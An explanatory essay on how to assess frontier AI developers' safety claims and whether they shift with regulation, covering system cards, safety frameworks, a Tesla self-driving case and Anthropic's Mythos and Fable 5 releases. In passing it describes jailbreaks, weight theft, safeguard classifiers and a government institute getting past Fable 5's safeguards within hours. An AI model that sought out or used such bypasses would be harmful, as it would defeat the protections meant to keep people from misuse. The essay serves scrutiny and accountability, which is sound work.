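# Do frontier AI developers' safety claims shift with regulatory pressure, and how to assess such claims

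## Who makes safety claims about frontier models, and to whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, whose GPT models run ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Elon Musk's xAI, France's Mistral, and China's Alibaba and DeepSeek also train large models. These companies make public statements about the dangers of their own products, which they generally know more about than their audience does. A safety claim is a statement that a model, or a service built on it, does or does not pose a given risk under given conditions.

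Critics of the industry say that developers' safety claims change with the listener. A company could tell a regulator that a model is safe and tell the market that the same model is dangerously powerful without lying, because people use "model" to mean either the trained system alone or the system with its safeguards. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, for example, it advertised stronger abilities in biology and cybersecurity, fields where the same skills can serve an attacker. In the same announcement, it promised its "most robust safety stack to date", meaning the safeguards around the trained system, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, a newsletter from a nonprofit research group. The announcement could therefore appeal to customers who wanted a powerful model and also reassure officials concerned about safety.

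### The model and the service built on it

The underlying model is the trained system without the filters and access limits that a developer places around it. Safeguards are measures that stop people from misusing a capable model, or stop the model from acting harmfully. They include software that screens questions and answers, monitoring of accounts for suspicious activity, and rules on who may have access. The deployed service is the model that users reach, with its safeguards in place. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is hard to classify, because it acts as a safeguard but changes the underlying model.

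In June 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos, which the Center for AI Safety describes as the version without safeguards, to trusted organisations. Both services use the same underlying model, but the claim "safe to release widely" could be true of only one of them.

Developers have sometimes released a service while admitting doubts about the underlying model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025. Tests before release could not rule out that those models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A safety claim about such a service depends on the safeguards, so it weakens as soon as someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past them.

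### Where developers speak

Most of the detailed claims appear in two kinds of document, system cards and safety frameworks. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards as of the release date. A safety framework is a published set of rules in which a developer promises how it will test its models, including ones it has not built yet, and what it will do if they prove dangerous. OpenAI calls its version a "preparedness framework", Anthropic a "responsible scaling policy", and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a "frontier safety framework".

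*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest with 8%; the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and the scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they do. The wording matters more to anyone trying to test a claim, because it is difficult to show that a company has broken a vague promise. On major decisions, including whether to halt development, most of the companies left themselves room with wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

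Developers also speak in places they do not control, such as hearings and courtrooms. The table lists the main places and the legal position in each, under US law unless it names another jurisdiction.

| Place | Main audience | Can a false statement there bring a penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post (the article announcing a model) | Customers, journalists, investors | Yes, if it misleads consumers |
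| System card | Researchers, journalists, officials, rival companies | Yes, in California, if it concerns catastrophic risk |
| Safety framework | Policymakers, researchers, large customers | Yes, in California, which also penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework |
| Filing with a regulator | Officials, often in confidence | Yes, including fines in the EU for misleading answers |
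| Testimony to lawmakers | Legislators, then the press | Yes; lying to Congress can be a crime even without an oath |
| Lobbying letter | Legislators, governors, their staff | Seldom |
| Court papers | Judges and the opposing side | Yes; courts can sanction lawyers and parties, and a false sworn declaration can be perjury |
| Share prospectus | Investors and the securities regulator | Yes; buyers of the shares can sue over important misstatements and omissions |
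| Interview | The general public | Seldom, unless it misleads investors or consumers |

The table's California entries are based on SB 53, a state law on frontier models that bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The ban is not limited to one type of document, so a lobbying letter or a podcast interview could in principle breach it. The table therefore uses "seldom" rather than "never".

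SB 53 has also changed the legal status of system cards, which companies used to publish by choice. The law requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a system card containing the required information satisfies this duty. The state can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

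Some of the most consequential safety statements are never published in full. In Europe, developers that follow the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the bloc's AI Act, write a framework and then a "Model Report" for each model. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the report to a model card, but it goes first to the European AI Office, which supervises these models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not listed. In California, large developers must also send a state agency regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Outsiders would have trouble noticing if a company described a model differently in such a filing than in its launch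 post.

An investigator with legal powers can compare what a company told buyers with what its employees recorded. On 14 October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sent OpenAI and Anthropic document demands of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for marketing materials as well as records of security incidents and safeguards.

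Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had warned in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. It also said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models. Securities law pushes companies to list whatever might go wrong, so alarming language that would be a boast in a launch post may be a lawyer's precaution in a prospectus.

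### Two questions inside the word "shift"

A developer's claims can shift between audiences or over time. In an audience split, the developer makes different claims about the same thing to different listeners in the same period. For example, a company might tell a state senate that its model gives a would-be attacker little beyond what a search engine offers, and in the same month tell corporate customers that the model outperforms professional hackers. In a shift over time, the developer changes what it tells the same listeners. The company might tell the senate in March that its model poses no serious risk of cyberattack, and in November that the risk is serious.

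Claims that change over time call for different evidence from claims that differ between audiences. If a company revises a claim between March and November, it may have trained a stronger model or run a new test in the meantime, and an honest speaker would then update the claim. New evidence is much less likely to explain why statements to two audiences differ within the same month. Those statements may still be compatible if one concerns the underlying model and the other the deployed service, or if both are true and the company chose each to suit its audience. They may also contradict each other, in which case at least one is false. Much of the public argument compares what a company told a legislature in one year with what it told investors in another. Because both the audience and the date changed, that comparison alone cannot establish which one accounts for the difference.

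A developer can play danger down by presenting a risk as small, well controlled, or no greater than the risk from tools people already have. It can also play danger up by presenting a model, or a whole class of models, as unusually hazardous. Developers are commonly suspected of reassuring regulators and stressing danger to the market, but they may also do the reverse. A company may stress danger to lawmakers when it wants rules that would bind its competitors, and stress safety to a hospital that is considering buying its product.

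### Official pressure since 2024

Regulatory pressure means a proposed law, a law in force, an investigation, an order or an official review before release that could harm the developer's interests. It can begin long before anyone can enforce a rule. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, until two years after the EU AI Act entered into force. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most measures for managing AI risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to turn some of them into law.

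- 1 August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, the first date in the phased timetable that Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) describes.
- 10 July 2025: independent experts' Code of Practice appears, giving developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act.
- 2 August 2025: the Act's duties for general-purpose models begin, though models already released have until August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.
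- 29 September 2025: California's governor signs SB 53.
- 19 December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, a similar state law, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* records.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect, by the account of the law firm Alston & Bird.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that sets up voluntary government access to the models with the most advanced cyber abilities, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them.
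- 12 June 2026: the US Commerce Department requires Anthropic to obtain an export licence for Claude Mythos and Fable, even for access by foreign nationals, as the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the US government's request.
- 30 June 2026: the Commerce Department withdraws the order on Anthropic's models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.
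- Summer 2026: the FTC opens its inquiry into AI companies, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* later reports.
- 2 August 2026: the European Commission gains the power to demand documents, examine general-purpose models, order fixes and impose fines, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.
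- Early October 2026: a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force tells AI companies to report and remedy security incidents immediately.
- 14 October 2026: the FTC demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic; on the same day several state attorneys general sue OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about the safety of its chatbot.
- 26 October 2026: the FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives.
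- January 2027: New York can begin to enforce the RAISE Act, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

The two American measures of early June had very different force. The president's executive order disclaimed any mandatory licence for releasing a new model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its separate export powers to impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. Developers had to argue their case during months of public debate over state bills such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and outsiders can still read much of what they said. A letter to a single company produces no comparable record, so evidence about claims made under that kind of pressure comes largely from the company and from officials who choose to speak.

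## What a safety claim asserts, and when two claims contradict each other

A critic has to work out what each of a developer's safety claims asserted before showing that the claims have shifted. "Our model is safe" has too little detail to check. An outsider can check a claim only if it has seven parts, and speakers at launches and hearings usually leave out several of them.

| Part | What it specifies | Example |
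|---|---|---|
| Object | The underlying model or the deployed service | The chatbot that the public can use |
| Hazard | The harm, and who might cause it | A person without training makes a toxin |
| Baseline | No risk at all, or the risk people already face from other tools | What the same person could do with a search engine |
| Conditions of use | Time, tools, number of attempts, and whether the user tries to defeat the safeguards | One day's work, no jailbreak |
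| Strength | Whether the speaker calls the harm possible, calls it likely or rules it out | "We found no measurable increase" |
| Date and evidence | When the speaker made the claim, and what tests existed by then | March, after one trial |
| Speaker | Who is talking, what access they had and what they stand to gain | The developer's head of policy |

The table should include the speaker, even though a claim's truth doesn't depend on who makes it, because readers need to know whose knowledge is behind it. An engineer who has used the model without safeguards knows things that a lobbyist or an outside tester may not. *Audit Cards* (2025), which proposes a standard format for published test reports, found that most reports omitted the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the kind of access they had to the model.

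### One trial, several true statements

A hypothetical trial shows how much each part of a safety claim matters. Suppose that in March a developer recruits 400 volunteers with no scientific training, divides them into four groups of 100 and gives each person a day to write a plan for making a toxin. Chemists then judge which plans would work.

| Tools allowed | Workable plans per 100 people |
|---|---|
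| Search engine | 10 |
| Search engine and the developer's deployed service | 11 |
| Search engine and the underlying model, without safeguards | 30 |
| Search engine and a rival's model, free to download | 28 |

The developer can truthfully tell a regulator that its service gave novices no measurable help beyond a search engine (11 against 10). If it changes only the object, from the service to the underlying model, it can also truthfully tell investors that its model tripled novices' success (30 against 10). It can then make the model sound harmless again by changing only the baseline, from the search engine to the rival's free model. Volunteers using the developer's model produced just two more workable plans per hundred than those using the rival's, a difference that could easily be chance.

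Conditions of use can also change whether a service is safe. Suppose the developer gave another 100 people the deployed service and a jailbreak, and 27 of them succeeded. The service would then be safe with ordinary users but dangerous with anyone who had the jailbreak.

The strength of a claim is easier to overlook. A trial with 100 people in each group cannot detect small effects. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference between 11 and 10 successes runs from about 7.5 fewer per hundred to about 9.5 more. The developer can therefore say that it found no measurable increase, but not that it ruled one out. A critic could truthfully reply that the service might help nine extra people per hundred.

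The trial covers one toxin, so the developer could call the service safe on that hazard and, in the same week, warn that it is a dangerous hacking tool without contradicting itself. If someone published a jailbreak in June, the March claim would still accurately describe the March trial, but the developer could not honestly repeat it in July as a description of the service. An outside tester with access only to the deployed service would honestly report finding no danger, while an employee who had seen the figure of 30 could honestly call the model dangerous.

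### Absolute and marginal risk

People argue most about the baseline. Absolute risk is the chance of harm when people use the model, regardless of what else they could have used. Marginal risk is the risk that the model adds to what people could already do with other tools, including rival models. In the invented trial, the underlying model's absolute figure is 30 successes per hundred. Its marginal figure is 20 compared with a search engine and 2 compared with the rival's model.

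There is a good case for measuring marginal risk, since withholding information that any library offers protects nobody. But developers use different baselines. In 2025, Anthropic added protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, aimed at help beyond what people could do "without large language models". That baseline doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists "net new" among its criteria for deciding which risks to track most closely. In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) object that a capability need not be new to cause severe harm.

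A baseline that includes rival models also rises with every release. Suppose five developers release models in turn, and each model raises the success rate by four percentage points over the best tool already available. Every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the success rate climbs from 10% to 30%. If the baseline were a world without language models, the fifth developer would have to report an increase of 20 points.

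### Two grounds for calling a model safe

A developer making a capability-based claim says the underlying model cannot do the dangerous thing. A developer making a safeguard-based claim accepts that the model can, or might be able to, do it but says safeguards prevent it.

A capability-based claim still holds if someone jailbreaks the model or steals it, because the model lacks dangerous capabilities. It fails if the tests underestimated the model. A safeguard-based claim fails if someone finds a jailbreak or steals the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

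Until May 2025, the leading developers relied on capability-based claims about biological weapons. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's policy requires these protections for a model that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this, but it could not clearly rule it out, as it had done for all its earlier models. In a longer report on the decision, Anthropic added that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tasks used as proxies for weapons work. The company described the step as precautionary and said it might remove the protections if further study showed they were unnecessary.

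By late August, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also said that their most powerful models might give extremists, though not states, substantial help in making biological weapons. All four companies now based their safety claims on safeguards, but they gave very different amounts of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI outlined their filters and published some evidence that they resist attack. Google DeepMind gave almost no detail, and xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were.

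Capability-based claims have become harder to support for other hazards as well. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher at the company. Once a model can, Anthropic must make a detailed case about misaligned goals under its own policy. Anthropic also said that ruling out this capability with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

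### Whether the tests supported the claims

Models improved during 2025, so honest developers could have changed their grounds for calling them safe. The earlier capability-based claims may still have lacked good evidence, and Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) argued in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* that they mostly did. Stein-Perlman read test reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and found that the companies usually published scores without explaining why they indicated safety.

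OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests. OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but it did not say what result would have shown that they could already do so. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests but did not compare them with human scores.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models through poor elicitation, the work testers do to draw out a model's full ability. A model may fail because it lacks a tool, gives up early or gets only one attempt, and users can fix all of these. A model that solves a task 10% of the time has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when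 it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. On one set of hacking tests that Meta had run, outside researchers raised a Meta model's score from 5% to 100% by improving elicitation.

The evidence has limits. Stein-Perlman acknowledges choosing the elicitation examples because they were bad; public information did not allow a systematic survey. Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest that its conclusion was right. Meta's model lacked dangerous hacking abilities, although Meta's tests could not have shown this. One reader of the essay defended the companies' high thresholds, arguing that models do better on short tests than on real work, which requires long memory and continued learning. That argument is reasonable, but a company that relies on it should state it, and Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies gave so little reasoning. *What do model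 reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with the STREAM reporting standard and also called for more openness.

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) proposes that developers report results for every model both with and without safeguards. The results without safeguards show how much harm could follow if the model were jailbroken or stolen, and the others show whether the safeguards work.

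To illustrate the point, the researchers tested four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them, and each of the other models with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the knowledge scores would have rated o1 and GPT-4o as equally dangerous. The compliance rates alone would also have been misleading, because they put o1 beside Gemini even though a successful jailbreak of o1 would reveal much more dangerous knowledge. The researchers had no access to the models without safeguards, so they estimated dangerous knowledge from questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. They present the exercise as a demonstration with arbitrary thresholds, not as a safety assessment.

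Most companies had published results only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that seldom refused requests, but gave no results with safeguards. Google gave only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities" from Llama 3.1, which Bowen and colleagues call vague. Results without safeguards matter most for Llama because anyone can download its weights for free and train the model to stop refusing.

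A developer might fear that attackers would use detailed scores to choose which model to target. It could still meet the minimum that Bowen and colleagues recommend by disclosing whether a model exceeds a danger threshold that the developer set in advance.

### Statements too loose to contradict

Much of what companies publish about safety is less specific than a test report. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, mostly opinion pieces and blog posts about new policies. The companies present safety as a continuous process of testing, monitoring and correction. They share responsibility for it among themselves, users and governments, but leave it unclear who would answer for harm that had occurred. De and colleagues argue that appeals to unpredictability, such as OpenAI's statement that "there is a limit to what we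 can learn in a lab", leave companies room for failure.

The study is interpretive, and its sample came from the top 25 search results for each company, so it is a better guide to public messaging than to system cards. It also defines safety more broadly than most engineers would, including equity and inclusion. Even so, its findings show why some safety claims are hard to compare. A company that calls safety "a journey" has not specified an object, hazard or strength, so no test could prove the claim wrong and no later statement could contradict it.

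A safety framework may commit a company to little. Coggins and colleagues sorted the clauses of OpenAI's April 2025 framework by whether they allow, encourage, request or demand an action by the company. By their reading, the framework requests tests for some biological, chemical and cyber risks and for AI that improves itself, but demands none. They also compared the framework with a catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk and found that 21 fell outside its testing priorities.

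Coggins and colleagues also traced who makes the decisions. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, can reject the group's recommendations or decide without it. The board can reverse those decisions but is not required to. They conclude that the framework does not guarantee any safety measure.

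Their method makes that conclusion almost inevitable. They count a clause as a demand only if nobody can work around it, and they describe the framework as "nothing more than a PDF file", so hardly any company policy could pass their test. Their finding about the chief executive is more useful. Overruling the advisers in a way the framework permits may not break it, and so may not expose the company to a fine in California.

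### Five relations between two statements

Critics often use "inconsistent" for several different problems. Five relations cover most of the cases.

Two statements contradict each other when all seven parts match and the statements cannot both be true. Suppose the developer in the invented trial told a regulator that its underlying model helped novices no more than a search engine did, and told investors that the same model tripled novices' success. At least one of those statements would be false. Contradiction is the only one of the five relations that is an inconsistency in the strict sense.

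In a conflicting implication, both statements are true, but they lead listeners to beliefs that cannot both be true. The developer tells legislators that "our AI" gave novices no measurable help, meaning the deployed service, and they conclude that the underlying model is weak. It tells investors that "our AI" tripled novices' success, and they conclude that the model is powerful. True statements can mislead as effectively as false ones because people act on what they infer, and an experienced speaker can usually predict what they will infer.

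Selective emphasis means telling the truth while leaving out a known fact that would change the listener's judgement. Stein-Perlman gives the example of LAB-Bench, a biology test. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said it no longer considered the test valid for ruling out danger. With Claude 4, it reported that its models fell below the test's threshold and did not repeat the warning. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving the warning out, but a reader who saw only the later report would have trusted the result too much.

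If a company promises to test every model before release and then skips a test, its conduct conflicts with its promise, but its statements do not contradict each other. Anyone who relied on the promise has still been misled. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it. Shortly before Anthropic had to meet its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, it narrowed the standard to exclude theft by insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that handle the weights. It could then say truthfully that it met the standard, but a customer who remembered the older version would have overestimated the protection.

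A revision to a safety claim is justified when new evidence or a new model warrants it. Anthropic's move to safeguards for Opus 4 is a plausible example, because the model did better than its predecessor on relevant tests. A revision misleads when the company tells one audience about it and lets another go on believing the old claim, or when it leaves the old claim on a sales page. An honest update can also mislead listeners if they take it as proof that the earlier statement was a lie.

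### A hard case: Tesla and the California DMV

Tesla sold an option called "Full Self-Driving Capability" while telling California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the feature was driver assistance. The case is a good test of these definitions because the DMV later released part of its record.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale published by SAE, a professional body. At Level 2 the car can steer and brake, but the driver must supervise it constantly. From Level 3 upward the car drives itself under at least some conditions, and at Level 5 it needs no driver anywhere. The grade mattered legally because Tesla would have needed a DMV permit before putting Level 3 features on public roads.

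In November 2020 Tesla told the DMV that its test software could not recognise or respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles or debris on the road, according to Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021). In December it added that the feature would remain at Level 2 even after release to all customers. Carscoops quotes a Tesla lawyer's letter stating that "neither Autopilot [Tesla's more basic driver assistance] nor FSD Capability is an autonomous system". Also in December, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told an interviewer that he was "extremely confident" of reaching Level 5 by the end of 2021, Ars Technica reports. In January 2021 Musk told investors on an earnings call that he was "highly confident" the car would be able to drive itself, according to *Tesla informs regulator that Level 5 autonomous driving unachievable by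 year end*.

DMV officials asked Tesla about the difference on a call with four of its representatives on 9 March 2021. The California DMV (2021) released an official's notes of the call to PlainSite, a legal transparency group. According to the notes, the officials asked one representative, CJ Moore, for an engineering view of Musk's prediction. Moore replied that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality", in the official's summary, and that Tesla was at Level 2. Tesla explained that Musk was extrapolating from the rate of improvement, but could not say whether that rate would bring it to Level 5 by the end of the year.

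According to the notes, Tesla also told the officials that higher levels of automation would require a driver to intervene only about once every one or two million miles, and the 824 cars in its trial had driven about 153,000 miles in total. That was too little driving to demonstrate such a rate, even if no driver had ever intervened.

Tesla gave buyers mixed messages. Its website carried a notice that the features "require active driver supervision" (Fortune, 2021). From May 2021, the same website also described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025).

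The DMV filed formal accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge ruled against Tesla two years later. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge found the name "Full Self-Driving" to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge considered "Autopilot" ambiguous, but found that a reasonable person could still have concluded that the car did not need constant attention. Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally, and that its sentence about trips without driver action described a future goal, but the judge pointed out that Tesla had written the sentence in the present tense.

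The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the proposed penalty, which was to suspend Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and avoided suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

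Tesla also sued to overturn the ruling. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports Tesla's argument that nobody could buy the features without repeatedly seeing statements that they do not make the car autonomous. Tesla added that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses.

The name "Full Self-Driving" contradicts the letters to the DMV if a product name counts as an assertion, because both described what the same feature could do on public roads in the same period. The judge treated the name as an assertion. If Tesla were right that buyers read it only as a label, the pair would be a conflicting implication, which is roughly how the judge saw "Autopilot". The judge found that both names broke California law, so a company can face penalties for a misleading implication as well as for a false statement.

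Musk's prediction is harder to classify. The letters described the feature Tesla was then testing, while Musk spoke of what Tesla's cars would do by the end of 2021. He could sincerely have been confident of something that Tesla's engineers doubted, so the prediction and the letters do not contradict each other. But investors who heard the prediction would have formed very different expectations from officials who read the letters, which makes the pair a conflicting implication.

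Tesla buyers sued the company, accusing it of falsely claiming that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. In October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let them sue as a group. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) explains that the buyers could not show that all of them had been exposed to the statement. The court did not decide whether the statement was false. Critics who allege that a developer makes different claims to different audiences must likewise show which audience received which claim.

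### The matching test

Before calling two statements inconsistent, a critic should align all seven parts:

1. Write out both statements in full, taking any missing parts from the surrounding text where possible.
2. Mark every part that differs.
3. Ask whether any of those differences could make both statements true.
4. Call the pair a contradiction only if none of them could.

Without the third step, the test would never find a contradiction, because any two statements differ in some way. Even a sentence repeated word for word has a new date, which matters only if the company learned something in between.

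Two statements about Claude Opus 4 show how the test works. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make CBRN weapons. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, on the same model. He told TIME magazine that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested "this might be possible".

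Kaplan's version is more frightening, but it does not contradict Anthropic's. The object and the date match, and a COVID-like virus falls within the wider hazard that Anthropic described. The claims are also similar in strength, since "might be possible" and "cannot rule out" both leave the question open. They would have contradicted each other if Kaplan had said that Anthropic's tests had settled the matter. The quotation gives no baseline, so a reader cannot tell how much of the danger Kaplan attributed to Opus 4 and how much to tools that people already had. When a missing part could determine whether two claims contradict each other, the critic should ask the company to supply it and leave the pair unclassified until it does.

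## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: one model before the public and the US government

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a new model from the public because of its hacking abilities. In June, it released a similar model with safeguards, describing it as safe for general use. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on that model. Anthropic replied that the bypass that prompted the order gave attackers nothing they didn't already have. Anthropic made nearly all of these claims in dated documents, so a critic can apply the matching test to their exact wording.

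### The warning of April 2026

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and writing exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement, said that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at both. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them.

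Journalists often sum up this decision by saying that Anthropic called the model too dangerous to release. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that the company had argued it was "too dangerous to release broadly", and Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, used almost the same words. The phrase does not appear in Anthropic's announcement or where the model's *System Card* (2026) explains the decision. In that explanation, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to make it generally available" because the model was so much more capable than its predecessor.

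The paraphrase is close but omits a condition. Anthropic said in April that it hoped to offer models of this class to all its users once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Someone who knew only the press version would take a public release in June for a reversal, even though the announcement gave reason to expect one eventually.

The paraphrase also obscures which hazard Anthropic warned about in April, making the warning seem broader than it was. In the system card that explained the restriction, Anthropic concluded that catastrophic risks "remain low" after considering chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research. It restricted the model largely because of the risk of cyberattacks, and it said its safety framework had not required the restriction.

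### One week in June

Anthropic repeated its condition twice before the launch. On 22 May, an update to *Project Glasswing* said that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 2 June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic and, as far as it knew, all other developers had "yet to develop" the safeguards that a general release would need. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards it called "robust enough for a general release".

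Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) drew attention to how far the company had moved since April. The change since 2 June is harder to explain. Anthropic made both statements to the public, about safeguards against the same hazard for the same class of model. The statements were only a week apart, so an honest revision would need new evidence from that week.

Anthropic probably did not make a breakthrough within the week. It later wrote that it had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before launch, and that people inside and outside the company had spent weeks attacking Fable 5's safeguards, so some version of the safeguards must have existed on 2 June. The last test results may have arrived during the week, and the earlier sentence may have described work that Anthropic did not yet consider finished. Anthropic did not date the tests in its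 launch post, so outsiders cannot check. Regulatory pressure is a poor explanation, because the government had not yet threatened the product. A better explanation is that Anthropic wanted to start selling Fable 5, and it wrote that its priority was to release the model "safely" but as soon as it could.

Fable 5 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5 are the same trained model. Fable 5 has extra classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange as it happens. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. The classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also limited help with building advanced AI models. Mythos 5 runs without the hacking classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to vetted partners.

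In its launch post, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use" and said that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. It also wrote that without safeguards people could use Fable 5 to cause serious damage. Critics later called these claims contradictory.

Anthropic qualified the safety claim the same day. It said that probably nobody could rule out a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that it aimed to make such methods slow and costly to find. Fable 5's *System Card* (2026) described breaking the hacking safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Outsiders, whom Anthropic offered rewards, had spent more than 1,000 hours trying without finding a universal jailbreak.

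The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, had made progress towards one. SC Media reported that AISI got past the safeguards for single questions within a few hours, and for some multi-step tasks after about two days, but did not complete a long attack. AISI cautioned that its testing period was too short for those times to measure the safeguards' strength.

### Amazon's finding and the government's order

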